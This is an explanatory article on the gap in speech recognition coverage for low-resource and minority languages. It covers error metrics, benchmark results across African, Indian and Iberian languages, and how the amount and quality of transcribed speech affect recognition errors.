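# Speech recognition for minority and low-resource languages: the coverage gap and the case for closing it

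## What is speech recognition, and when does it cover a language?

Speech recognition is software that turns speech, recorded or live, into written text. Engineers also call it speech-to-text or automatic speech recognition (ASR). It captions online videos, takes dictation on phones, passes spoken requests to voice assistants and makes archives of recordings searchable. For people who cannot hear a conversation or cannot type, it may be the main way to take part.

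Speech recognition works well enough in English and a few dozen other languages that most users give it little thought. A language is under-served if speech recognition for it does not exist or makes too many mistakes to be useful. Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages are under-served.

### From sound to text

Take the sentence "It's time for lunch", an example from a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*. A microphone turns the sound into a long list of numbers, commonly 16,000 for each second. The software cuts the list into overlapping slices, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. For every slice it measures how much energy the sound carries in each of about 80 bands of pitch. These measurements are the audio features. If the sentence takes a second and a half to say, it has now become about 150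 columns of 80 numbers. (Some newer systems skip the pitch bands and learn their own features from the raw sound.)

The features go into an encoder, a neural network that merges neighbouring slices and then relates each stretch of sound to all the others. It outputs a new list of numbers for each stretch, representing the sound in its context. Context helps because the "t" in "it's" and the "t" in "time" sound slightly different but must be transcribed as the same letter.

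A decoder then turns the encoder's output into text. The simpler design, called CTC, assigns a character or a blank to every stretch of sound, then merges repeats and drops the blanks. The other common design writes one unit at a time from left to right, choosing each based on the sound and the text so far. The units can be single characters, such as "i" and "t", or word pieces, which are fragments such as "lun" and "ch".

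Writing from left to right helps with spelling, since "ch" is a likely continuation of "time for lun" even when the recording is poor. It also allows hallucination, which is fluent or repeated output that does not match what anyone said. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives an example in Khasi, a language of north-east India. The speaker was reading a passage about Jacob and Leah, but Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, produced a Malay sentence meaning "thank you for watching".

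Most current systems learn in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network processes large amounts of audio without transcripts. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), which presents Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, describes a common method. The training program hides stretches of a recording, and for each hidden slice the network has to pick the real sound from a set that also contains 100 decoys from elsewhere in the recording. The recording supplies the right answer, so no one has to transcribe it. The network learns a good representation of speech sounds and of how they follow one another.

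Fine-tuning, the later stage, continues the training on recordings paired with accurate transcripts. The transcript is the correct output, and somebody who can write the language has to provide it because the audio does not contain it. Keren and colleagues left German out of the training of one recogniser and then gave it the German for "what comes next", "was kommt als nächstes". It returned "vas komt als nekstes". That is close to correct German when read aloud, but the spelling is wrong because nothing in the training had shown how Germans spell.

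### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A person transcribes the recording, and a program aligns the recogniser's output with that transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and added words (insertions).

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The character error rate (CER) is calculated in the same way as WER, but with characters instead of words, usually including spaces. WER can exceed 100% when a recogniser produces long stretches of text that nobody spoke, because added words count as errors.

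The two measures can give very different scores for the same output. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) built a test from a studio recording of Mali's constitution in Bambara, the country's most widely spoken language. In the five-word phrase "dakun filanan jamana ka yeremahoroya", a Meta model split the last word, a compound meaning sovereignty or independence, into "yerema horoya". WER counts this as one substitution ("yerema" for the whole compound) and one insertion ("horoya"), which makes 2 errors in 5 words, or 40%. CER counts only one extra space among 36 characters, or 2.8%. In a seven-word phrase with more compounds, the same kind of split produced a WER of 85.7% and a CER of 5.9%.

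WER heavily penalizes languages that build long words, because one slip makes the whole word count as an error. It is also unreliable where word boundaries are unclear. Thai and Vietnamese have no obvious separators between words, as *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) points out, so the word count depends on how someone chooses to split the text.

Unsettled spelling causes the same trouble. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, ran a recogniser on 22 Indian languages and asked experienced transcribers to correct its output but leave any acceptable spelling. The corrected transcripts differed from the original human ones by 20.4 points of WER on average. Some of the difference came from human error and unclear audio, but much of it was legitimate variation.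 Accepting every valid spelling lowered the best system's WER by 6.3 points on average, and from 30.1% to 16.0% in Malayalam.

CER is probably the better measure for comparisons across many languages and scripts, but a low CER can still mean that many words are wrong. If words have five letters and one character in ten is wrong, at random, about 41% of words contain a mistake (1 − 0.9⁵). Real results look similar. The best model that Zolkepli fine-tuned on 50 low-resource languages reached a CER of 9.5% and a WER of 35.2%. Zolkepli calls output of this quality a draft to correct.

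CER also treats all characters alike, though some carry more meaning than others. Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, uses high, mid and low tones to tell words apart, and writers mark them with accents. Neither CER nor WER distinguishes a wrong tone from a harmless misspelling. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) measured tones separately in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*. Their best Yoruba system had a WER of 78.8% and a CER of 30.5%, and it got 37.2% of the tones wrong.

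An average error rate over mixed speech can also mislead users into thinking that a system recognises a language when it barely does. Many Yoruba speakers switch to English and back within a sentence. On recordings of such speech, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found a WER of 71.2% for the large version of Whisper. The error rate was 36.8% on the English words and 98.9% on the Yoruba words.

Finally, an error rate applies only to recordings like those it was measured on. Recognisers make far fewer errors on read speech than on spontaneous speech, even in English. For systems from 2023 and 2024, Jurafsky and Martin put WER at about 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 11% for phone calls between relatives and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

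### Low-resource, minority and endangered languages

Most under-served languages are low-resource, meaning that little transcribed speech and digital text exists in them. Strictly, the term has nothing to do with the number of speakers, but researchers use it loosely, and nearly any language is short of data for some task. In *ABAQUS*, an index of the resources available for 8,168 languages, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 language technology papers. They found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. In *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, Hämäläinen (2021) complained that colleagues had applied it even to Japanese and Dutch.

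A language can also stop being low-resource. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues for the term "low-resourced" because it describes a state, not a permanent property, and cites Arabic as a language that is no longer low-resourced.

A minority language is spoken by a minority of a country's people, and it may be well or poorly resourced. Hungarian is a minority language in Romania, where its speakers benefit from what developers have built for Hungary. Welsh has no larger country to draw on in this way, but Massoud and Ahmadi found that Welsh and Basque have far more resources than their small populations would suggest, and they credit institutions and communities that worked on the languages. Bambara is low-resource but is not a minority language in Mali, where it is dominant.

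A language is endangered when parents are ceasing to pass it on to their children. Uneme, in Nigeria's Edo state, is both endangered and low-resource. It had no public collection of transcribed speech until Chen and colleagues recorded about eight hours of it in 2025. Bambara is not endangered, and a recogniser for it would serve millions of fluent speakers today, whereas Uneme needs both a recogniser and new speakers, whom software alone will not produce.

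### What counts as one language

The figure of 7,000 comes from ISO 639-3, an international standard that gives each language a three-letter code. Keren and colleagues note that no strict scientific definition of a language exists and treat the codes as a practical convention. They sometimes departed from the codes when deciding what to include. For example, Romansh, in Switzerland, has one code, but they kept two of its varieties separate because volunteers who record Romansh also separate them.

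Other codes are too broad. The standard has 63 codes for groups of related languages, and the one for Malay covers 36 others, including Indonesian. This can distort measures of which languages are poorly served. Massoud and Ahmadi gave a Malay code with roughly 250 million speakers a score of only 24 out of 100, while Indonesian ranked 11th in the world, mostly because developers file nearly all the data from that family of closely related varieties under Indonesian. Some data is also mislabelled. Keren and colleagues had proficient speakers check samples in 206 languages and found the wrong code in 20 of them.

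A recogniser must also output text in a particular script and spelling. Mandarin has traditional and simplified characters, and Urdu appears in more than one script, so a system can transcribe the words correctly and still produce text that a reader cannot use. Bambara has an official spelling that not everyone has adopted. For 2,586 languages, the reference site ScriptSource lacks enough information about which script people use, though some of these languages may be written. Keren and colleagues included only languages with an established writing system. A language without one has no correct transcript for training or scoring a recogniser.

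About 150 of the ISO codes belong to signed languages, such as Hausa Sign Language in Nigeria. Speech recognition works only on audio, so a count of the languages it might one day cover has to exclude these. Recognising signs from video is a separate technology with its own shortage of data.

### Listed, tested, usable

A system's coverage is the set of languages it is said to support. A claim such as "supports 1,600 languages" may mean that the developer lists them, that somebody has tested them, or that people can use the result, and the number of languages shrinks with each stricter meaning.

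A developer's list of supported languages doesn't show how well a system recognizes each one. Across the 29 multilingual models that Zolkepli compared, these lists run from 4 languages to more than 1,600. A language may be listed because the training data contained some of it, with no guarantee of how much or of how well the system performs. The criterion can also change while the model stays the same. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Speech to text*, a guide for developers, said that Whisper was trained on 98 languages but named only the 57 with a WER under 50%. By November OpenAI had rewritten the guide to give 98 supported languages, 41 more for the same model, and to note that accuracy varies.

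Testing means that someone has run the system on recordings with known transcripts and published the error rate. Omnilingual ASR supports more than 1,600 languages, and Keren and colleagues reported results by language family for 1,570, of which 78% had a CER of 10% or lower. Most claims of support are far less well documented. But test recordings in small languages often come from a handful of people reading aloud in quiet rooms, sometimes from religious texts, so a good score is weak evidence that the system will work on a phone call or in a clinic. An overall score also doesn't show which sounds the system missed. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) raises the case of languages such as Xhosa and Zulu, which a system may be listed as supporting even though it drops the click consonants that distinguish words.

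Whether a system is usable depends on the job. Diallo and colleagues suggest a WER below 10% for transcribing meetings or court proceedings and below 15% for a voice assistant, with captions for deaf viewers at least as demanding. By the rough arithmetic above, a system with a CER of 10% can get four words in ten wrong, so it can fall short of all these thresholds. Omnilingual ASR's training data includes Bambara, but the largest version that Diallo and colleagues tested still had a WER of 62.6% on the constitution. The best of their 37 systems had a WER of 47%, and even at that rate they expect that correcting the text could take longer than typing it from scratch.

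## How much worse is speech recognition in under-served languages?

The largest version of Whisper has a word error rate (WER) of about 3.5% on English audiobooks. Its WER is 63% in Swahili, 94% in Yoruba and 166% in Amharic, although OpenAI counts all three languages as supported. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) measured the rates for the three African languages on recordings that were mostly read aloud.

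That version of Whisper dates from 2023, and newer recognisers do much better in some languages. The size of the remaining gap depends on the language, the recogniser and, more than it should, who chose the test recordings.

### Results by amount of training speech

The widest measurement is the one that Keren and colleagues published for Omnilingual ASR in November 2025. They grouped languages by how much transcribed speech the recogniser had trained on, left out any with less than half an hour of speech to check against, and averaged the CER in each group. For their largest model the results were:

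| Transcribed training speech | Languages | Mean CER | Languages with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

In the bottom group, nearly one character in five is wrong on average, and 351 languages miss even the lenient target of a 10% character error rate.

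Error rates also vary widely within the bottom group. Among 11 languages with five to ten hours of training speech each, Keren and colleagues found that the same model's CER ranged from 1.3% in Puno Quechua, in Peru, to 38.9% in Eloyi, in Nigeria. Hours of data clearly matter, but they are a poor guide to how well the model will do in any one language.

Keren and colleagues also compared Omnilingual with Whisper large-v3 on FLEURS, a standard test made of sentences read aloud, using only the 81 languages that both support. The average CER was 5.6% for Omnilingual and 22.6% for Whisper, and Omnilingual was more accurate in 65 of the 81 languages. Whisper's average is raised by the many languages it handles very badly. On audiobooks in eight well-resourced languages, Whisper was slightly more accurate, with a CER of 2.0% against 2.4%.

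Some of Omnilingual's lead probably comes from having other FLEURS recordings in its training data. To measure this effect, the team trained a smaller model on everything except FLEURS. Its CER on FLEURS was 21.0%, compared with 12.0% for the same model trained on the full mix. Leaving out Common Voice, a large collection that volunteers record for the Mozilla Foundation, raised the CER on that collection from 19.6% to 33.5%. The training data still included the languages, but not those particular speakers, microphones and kinds of sentence. People dictating into their phones are also new to the model, so the higher figures are closer to what users should expect.

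### Scripture and conversation

Many of the languages in the middle row of the table score well because of recorded scripture readings. Meta trained its earlier multilingual recogniser, MMS, on about 45,000 hours of transcribed speech in some 1,100 languages, or roughly 40 hours each. Most of those recordings are religious readings, which are clean and have only a handful of speakers per language. Omnilingual was trained on the same collection, and Keren and colleagues say that it largely determines their averages by language.

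Omnilingual's average CER is 2.0% for languages of the Amazon basin and 9.1% for Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Spanish and Hindi. This gap probably reflects easier tests rather than better recognition of the Amazonian languages. They likely appear mainly as scripture, while the Indo-European languages also face harder tests.

For its own new collection, Meta paid native speakers to talk freely in answer to questions. One Omnilingual model had a CER of 3.1% on the scripture collection and 20.8% on this one. The two sets hold mostly different languages, and those in the second have only about ten hours of transcribed speech each, so the 18-point difference combines the effects of spontaneous speech and scarce data.

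Thirteen languages allow a cleaner comparison because they appear both in older collections and in new recordings that Meta commissioned or funded. A model trained on only the older material for these languages, much of it studio reading, had a CER of 39.5% on the new recordings. Adding new recordings to the training data reduced this to 11.5%. Unscripted speech and the number of different speakers seem to cause more difficulty than background noise. Among languages with clips at every noise level, the largest model's mean CER stayed at or below 10% for all but the noisiest 1% of clips.

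### Bambara: 37 recognisers and one constitution

An average over 1,600 languages can't show how well recognition works for speakers of any one of them. Diallo and colleagues published detailed results for Bambara in February 2026. Their recording is an hour of one man reading Mali's constitution in standard Bambara, with no French mixed in. They cut it into 500 clips and left in eight that contain only silence or music, to test whether recognisers would invent words for them.

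| Recogniser | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| RobotsMali's best model (by WER) | 46.8% | 16.0% |
| Djelia's newer model | 47.5% | 13.6% |
| Meta's MMS | 61.1% | 14.7% |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest tested | 62.6% | 15.1% |
| NVIDIA's Parakeet | 100.1% | 49.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 121.1% | 75.1% |

The unmodified versions of Whisper had error rates from 106.8% to 123.2%. Whisper was not trained on Bambara, and recognisers tend to hallucinate in languages they were not trained on. For one sentence, two versions produced text in Arabic script and the medium-sized version produced a long row of sixes.

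The top eight models all specialise in Bambara. One of them, with 114 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), reached a WER of 48.3%. The largest Omnilingual model has almost 70 times as many parameters, but its WER was 14 points higher. RobotsMali and Djelia built all eight models, and some of the test's designers belong to those two organisations, so the results call for some caution. But that overlap hardly explains the gap between these models and Whisper.

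The 47% WER may overstate or understate the best result Bambara speakers could get. The test recording is close to ideal, and phone calls, background noise and the French that many Malians mix into their speech would all make recognition worse. But the vocabulary is legal and formal, while most Bambara training data is simplified everyday talk. WER also rises when recognisers split Bambara's compound words. A clear speaker on an ordinary subject might well get a lower error rate than the constitution recording. The test also uses a single voice, so small differences between similarly ranked models mean little.

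### Conversation in African languages

The most useful evidence on unscripted speech comes from a follow-up to AfriVox. Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, took conversations from two large collections, which the Gates Foundation and Google had funded, and added ten hours of podcasts, interviews and other public recordings. They reported results for five recognisers in 14 languages. These are the WERs for four of the languages, with the average for all 14:

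| Recogniser | Kinyarwanda | Swahili | Yoruba | Fulani | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 | 6.6% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 35.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.5% | 7.6% | 29.6% | 72.9% | 32.1% |
| Omnilingual (7B) | 10.4% | 7.8% | 36.1% | 55.7% | 32.2% |
| Omnilingual (1B) | 13.8% | 9.7% | 36.5% | 56.9% | 33.9% |
| Omnilingual (300M) | 21.5% | 15.2% | 43.8% | 58.8% | 39.2% |

All three authors work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They disclose this and ran every model under the same conditions, and rival models came first in five of the 14 languages. Even so, two of their choices may have helped Sahara. To find faulty test clips, they listened to those on which their best-performing model made unusually many errors, and removed the bad ones. If that model was Sahara, they were checking the clips Sahara did worst on. They also ran only the faster, CTC versions of Omnilingual,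 which Keren and colleagues had already found less accurate than the versions that produce text from left to right. Sahara probably does lead in most of these languages, but by less than the averages suggest.

The differences between languages are larger than those between recognisers. In Swahili and Kinyarwanda the best WER is about 7%, good enough for a voice assistant by the thresholds that Diallo and colleagues suggest. In Fulani the best is 35%, and Google's Gemini gets nearly three words in four wrong. Fulani has about 37 million speakers, more than twice as many as Kinyarwanda. (The test includes only 46 Fulani sentences, so the exact figure is shaky.)

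The very good scores may be unreliable too. Conversational speech should be harder to recognise than read speech, yet the largest Omnilingual model had a WER of 22.2% on the older, mostly read Kinyarwanda test and 10.4% on the newer, conversational one. Awobade and colleagues suspect that the newer test resembles, or overlaps with, the models' training data. This is plausible because much of the newer test comes from African Next Voices, which also supplied 7,200 hours of Omnilingual's training speech. Where the project had not set aside test recordings, the AfriVox-v2 team chose its own, and developers may already have trained on some of them.

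The team also scored sentences with numbers and sentences with names separately. Sahara's WER was 20.3% with numbers and 23.1% with names; Gemini's was 31.1% and 31.7%. The team calls this a critical failure mode. A reader can often guess a missing preposition but can't guess a dose or a sum of money. But the scores cover whole sentences, so they don't show how often the number or name itself was wrong. Gemini did no worse on sentences with numbers than on general talk (32.8%).

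*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent test, found similar results. It tested 52 openly available models on nearly 200,000 clips in 39 African languages. The best model, again the largest Omnilingual one, had a median CER of 9% and a median WER of 34%. Meta made all 11 of the models with a median CER of 20% or less. The next best model after those had a median CER of 46%, and Whisper large-v3 had a CER of 81% and a WER of 98%.

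Keren and colleagues list all six collections in that test, at least in earlier versions, among the sources of Omnilingual's training data. Muchai and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always disclose their training data, so the scores can rank models but can't show how accurate the models would be on new speech. The error rate on new speech may therefore be higher than one word in three.

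### Commercial systems in India

The most informative public test of newer commercial systems, including those from Microsoft and Google, comes from India. Josh Talks (2026), an Indian media company, built the Voice of India benchmark with researchers at AI4Bharat and IIT Madras. It covers 15 languages and accepts legitimate spelling variants, so its error rates should be lower than ordinary WER on the same speech.

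In this test Scribe v2, from the American company ElevenLabs, had an error rate of 5.9% in Hindi, 7.9% in Bengali, 10.3% in Marathi and 19.6% in Telugu. It was one of the steadier systems. Josh Talks found that several competitors exceeded 40% in at least one language, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini Transcribe exceeded 100% in three. Telugu, where Scribe v2 made about one error for every five words, has more than 80 million speakers, so high error rates also affect widely spoken languages.

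Some languages have no score because a speech recognition service does not support them. According to Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026), Microsoft's service did not support seven of the 15 languages in August 2026, among them Telugu, Gujarati, Kannada and Punjabi. An average over the eight supported languages leaves out the users who are worst off.

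### Why the headline figures flatter

Microsoft released a new recogniser in September 2026. *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average WER of 5.2% over 60 languages on FLEURS. The result is impressive and there is no reason to doubt it. But the test sentences are read aloud, the 60 languages are presumably ones for which Microsoft had enough data to offer a service, and a few of them could have a much higher WER than the average.

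Read speech is the most serious of these problems. Josh Talks complain that Indian-language systems post single-digit error rates on academic tests and then do badly with real callers. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports that leading systems that do well on FLEURS and Common Voice perform poorly on YouTube recordings less than a year old, in seven regional varieties of Arabic, five South-East Asian languages, Japanese and Korean. Japanese and Korean have plenty of data, so small languages aren't the only ones where accuracy falls outside the standard tests. But the fall does more harm in a language whose error rate starts at 35% than in one that starts at 5%.

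A model can also score misleadingly well if it was trained on the test recordings. Awobade and colleagues checked for this in their first AfriVox test by separating old public recordings of African-accented English from newly collected ones. Whisper's largest version had a WER of 10% to 13% on the old sets and 19% to 26% on the new ones. Its developers may have trained it on the old recordings, but the new ones, which include parliamentary debates, may also be harder to transcribe.

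The scoring method can also make results look better. CER usually looks better than WER, as in PazaBench, where CER is 9% and WER is 34%. The first AfriVox test also strips accents from the text before scoring, so a Yoruba transcript with no tone marks would not be penalised for omitting them.

For the smallest languages, often nobody has tested a recogniser except the project that built it. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recogniser for 65 Indian languages and dialects, many of which have no other system. For 24 of them, it had less than one hour of transcribed training speech. For many of the 65, the only test available uses other recordings from VAANI, a large Indian speech collection that also supplied training data. That is a sensible start, but it can't show how well the recogniser would handle speech from other sources.

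Averages also hide differences between speakers. López, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested 11 systems in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* and found that most made fewer errors for men than for women, with a gap of 17 points for NVIDIA's Canary. The recordings were not balanced between the sexes, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Some benchmarks instead make speech recognition look worse than it is. In PazaBench, Arabic has a median CER above 90%, among the highest of the 39 languages. Muchai and colleagues attribute this largely to its script, but their median covers all 52 models, including 19 that were trained only on English and could not be expected to produce Arabic. In the first AfriVox test, Gemini 3 Flash had a WER of 12% in Arabic. A trial run for *WaxalNet* (2026), a test of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, showed that faulty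 human transcripts can also raise error rates. An error rate for an under-served language is therefore best read together with the recordings, models and scoring rules used to produce it.

### Small languages that do well

For dictation in European languages and Mandarin, the newest commercial systems perform similarly, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* reports a WER below 10% for most of them. Error rates for some minority languages are nearly as low, though these languages have far fewer speakers than Fulani or Telugu.

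López and colleagues tested speech recognition systems on Catalan, Basque and Galician alongside Spanish and Portuguese, with German and Turkish for comparison. Scribe v2 averaged a WER of 6.5% over the seven languages, and Meta's SeamlessM4T, whose licence forbids commercial use, averaged 8.1%. Both performed consistently across languages. For the other systems, Basque was usually the hardest, and Catalan was also difficult. Omnilingual's mid-sized model averaged 16.6% and Whisper large-v3 19.3%. Two NVIDIA models that cover 25 languages, but not Basque, produced nearly random output on it.

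López and colleagues describe Basque and Galician as under-resourced, while Massoud and Ahmadi's index ranks Basque far above what its population would predict. Both are right, because Basque has much less data than Spanish but much more than most languages of its size. For the three Iberian test sets, about 30 volunteers per language read sentences aloud, so the good scores probably overstate accuracy on spontaneous speech.

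Other small European languages do well with even less data. In Keren and colleagues' group of 11 languages with five to ten hours of training speech, the largest Omnilingual model had a CER of 5.1% in Asturian, 4.1% in Upper Sorbian (a Slavic language of eastern Germany) and 4.0% in Võro, from southern Estonia. Each has a close relative with plenty of recordings, such as Spanish for Asturian and Estonian for Võro, which probably helps. With a similar amount of training speech, the model's CER was 26.8% in a Nigerian variety of Fulani. Marathi, an Indian language, has around a hundred times as many speakers as Welsh, but each had under 100 hours in the same training data.

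At least two recognisers lose little accuracy on Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers. Fulani has nearly 37 million speakers, but no recogniser in either AfriVox test got a word error rate much below 35% on it.

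## Why does a shortage of transcribed speech cause errors?

A recogniser learns from recordings and transcripts, so Fulani's millions of extra speakers don't improve it until somebody records and transcribes their speech. In a language with little data, a few dozen more hours of transcribed speech would remove some errors. Others come from careless transcripts, training speech that differs from real conversation, the design of the recogniser or the scoring.

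### What the transcripts teach

Keren and colleagues' experiment with German showed that speech recognition models have to learn spelling from transcripts. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents transcribed speech in 19 African languages, which Google Research and its African partners collected by asking people to describe pictures. One speaker of Akan, a major language of Ghana, said "Nipa no bi hyɛ fugu", which roughly means that somebody is wearing a smock. Before any training on the collection, Google's Gemma 3n transcribed this as "Nipa ne bi shefugu".

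Akan spells a sound close to the English "sh" as "hy", so Gemma got the sound roughly right but spelled it the English way. It also ran two words together. People don't pause between words when they talk, so a model has to learn from transcripts where to put spaces, too. After Gemma was fine-tuned on the Akan transcripts, its version differed from the human one only by an extra "n".

Transcripts also teach a model which words exist and which tend to follow which. Ordinary written text can teach this as well. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained models on 13 languages and measured how much written text helps. Meta's XLS-R model, fine-tuned on 100 hours of Luganda, a Ugandan language, had a WER of 42.9%. They then added a simple language model, built from nine million words of written Luganda,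 that favours common sequences of up to five words. WER fell to 20.7% with no additional speech.

So about half of those errors came from a lack of text, which is often easier to find than transcribed speech. The Luganda recordings are of people reading sentences aloud, which suits a language model built from written text. For Bemba, spoken in Zambia, adding a language model raised WER from 42.5% to 58.5%. The Bemba recordings are conversations, and the team had only 1.7 million words of text.

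### Kinyarwanda from 1 hour to 1,400

In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), Akera, Nafula and colleagues at Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, measured how much each extra hour of transcribed speech improves recognition. They fine-tuned separate copies of Whisper large-v3 on different amounts of Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, drawn from about 1,400 hours of speech on health, government, finance, education and farming. Each copy then transcribed the same 1,000 clips, which were kept out of the training.

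| Hours of training speech | WER | CER | Extra hours per point of WER removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 25.4% | |
| 1 | 47.6% | 17.0% | (WER rose) |
| 50 | 12.5% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10.9% | 2.8% | 31 |
| 200 | 9.8% | 2.6% | 93 |
| 500 | 8.2% | 2.2% | 190 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.0% | 850 |
| About 1,400 | 7.1% | 1.9% | 780 |

A single hour of transcribed speech made the word error rate slightly worse but the character error rate much better. The model had probably begun to learn Kinyarwanda spelling but still got at least one letter wrong in nearly half the words.

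By 50 hours, WER had fallen to 12.5%, which Akera and colleagues consider good enough for a transcript that a person then corrects. The next 150 hours lowered it by 2.7 points, and the 1,200 hours after that by another 2.7. Beyond 50 hours, each doubling of the data removed roughly a tenth of the remaining errors. Banga, Dhir and colleagues cite a similar pattern from Whisper's original training in *Monsoon* (2026), where a language's WER halved with every sixteen-fold increase in hours, or fell about 16% per doubling.

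Fifty more hours of transcribed speech improve recognition far more for a language that has almost none than for one that already has a thousand. This is probably because the common sounds and words appear early, and later hours mostly repeat them while slowly adding rare words.

Fifty hours of transcribed speech will not necessarily produce a working recogniser in every language. Akera and colleagues point out that their test recordings have little background noise and too few kinds of speaker. Whisper also started with a low WER for an African language, 44.4% before any fine-tuning. Diack and colleagues measured the same version at between 99% and 168% on their 19 languages. When Nahabwe and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Whisper model on a different collection of Kinyarwanda, its WER was still 49% with 50 hours of speech and 32.4% with 200.

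### The same hours in other languages

Nahabwe and colleagues varied the training data from 1 hour to as many as 400. These are the lowest WERs that any of their models reached in seven of the languages, without the help of a separate language model:

| Language | Kind of speech | 1 hour | 50 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | Read | 22.2% | 2.1% | |
| Xhosa | Read | 27.5% | 5.9% | |
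| Swahili | Read | 24.8% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| Luganda | Read | 55.7% | 30.1% | 24.9% |
| Akan | Conversation | 45.6% | 29.8% | 28.0% |
| Ewe | Descriptions of pictures | 47.9% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Bemba | Conversation | 53.6% | 38.3% | 36.2% |

With 50 hours of transcribed speech per language, the error rate ranges from 2% to 38%. Nahabwe and colleagues attribute much of this range to the kind of speech, since models learn read speech faster. That fits the top and bottom of the table, but Swahili and Luganda are in the middle even though they are also read speech. Each language also has its own test recordings, so the table can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty.

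In several of the rows, the error rate seems to stop falling as transcribed speech is added. In Swahili, this happened with only one model, Meta's MMS, which improved only from 21.6% to 20.9% between 50 and 400 hours, while XLS-R went from 26.4% to 11.4% on the same recordings. In Akan and Ewe, all four models ended within about three points of one another at 100 hours, so the cause is more likely to lie in the recordings, the transcripts or the language than in any one model. The team had no more than 100 hours for either language, so a thousand might still reduce errors.

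### Faulty transcripts

Akera and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu speech from Kenya. The median WER over 6,910 test clips was 26.3%, about twice the figure for Kinyarwanda after fine-tuning on only 50 hours. To find out why, they took the 2,187 clips with a WER of 40% or more and used simple rules to sort them.

In 844 of these clips, or 38.6%, the human transcript was noisy or unclear. Some transcripts contained notes such as "(inaudible)", some had an unusual number of non-letter characters, and others were very short. Repetition loops accounted for 4.4% of the bad clips and very long passages for 5.2%. Nearly half had no clear cause.

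The 38.6% refers to test transcripts, where faults make the model look worse than it is but don't affect what it learns. The figure may also be too high, because the rules count any very short transcript with a high WER as suspect, and in some of those cases the transcript may be right and the model wrong. But if the training transcripts have the same faults, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't, the model has learned from them.

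Banga and colleagues tested how data quality affects training in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. They recorded phone conversations between strangers and made two training sets of 1,000 hours per language. For the first, they checked the language and had people transcribe the audio once. For the second, they screened out bad audio, corrected the transcripts in five rounds and chose clips with rarer words. Then they fine-tuned the same version of Whisper on each set.

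The careful set produced 10% to 39% fewer errors, with the largest gain in Telugu. Increasing the careful data from 1,000 hours to the full 3,500 or so cut errors by a further 11% to 14% on a test of Indian conversational speech. Checking and selecting the data therefore reduced errors about as much as using three and a half times as much data, and by a good deal more in Telugu. The team was testing its own method, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the choice of clips, but the effect is large enough to take seriously. The comparison also leaves out how much five rounds of checking add to the cost of each hour.

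Unsettled spelling is a milder form of the same problem. If transcribers write one word in two ways, each spelling gets only part of the examples, and the model cannot predict which one the test transcript will use. Diack and colleagues had a second person check over 30% of their transcribed clips, and the two versions differed in 4.8% of characters. If those differences were spread evenly over five-letter words, they would affect about one word in five. Real disagreements cluster, so the true figure is probably lower. Even a perfect recogniser would be marked wrong for some of these differences, and more hours of speech from the same transcribers would not fix that.

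### Invented text and the wrong script

When a decoder that generates text from left to right has had little training on a language, it can get little information from the audio, so its output depends mainly on which text is likely. Most of that text comes from the languages with the most data.

Diack and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, Whisper large-v3 transcribed 50.8% of 3,420 Amharic clips in the wrong script, such as Arabic. Nearly all the other transcripts were made up. In Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, 76.8% of transcripts were made up or gibberish. One clip described plants and a flower, but Whisper produced several sentences of French in which a woman called Marika introduces herself. By comparison, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contain unsupported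 content.

Fine-tuning on roughly 200 hours of each language stopped Whisper from writing in the wrong script but introduced new errors. In Amharic, 55.6% of the outputs contained broken characters. Whisper stores each Amharic letter as three bytes and can split those bytes between pieces of text, so "medhanit", meaning medicine, came out as "med". In Malagasy, 86.6% of the outputs broke down into repetitions such as "ny ny ny". The word error rate was still 93% in Amharic and 106% in Malagasy.

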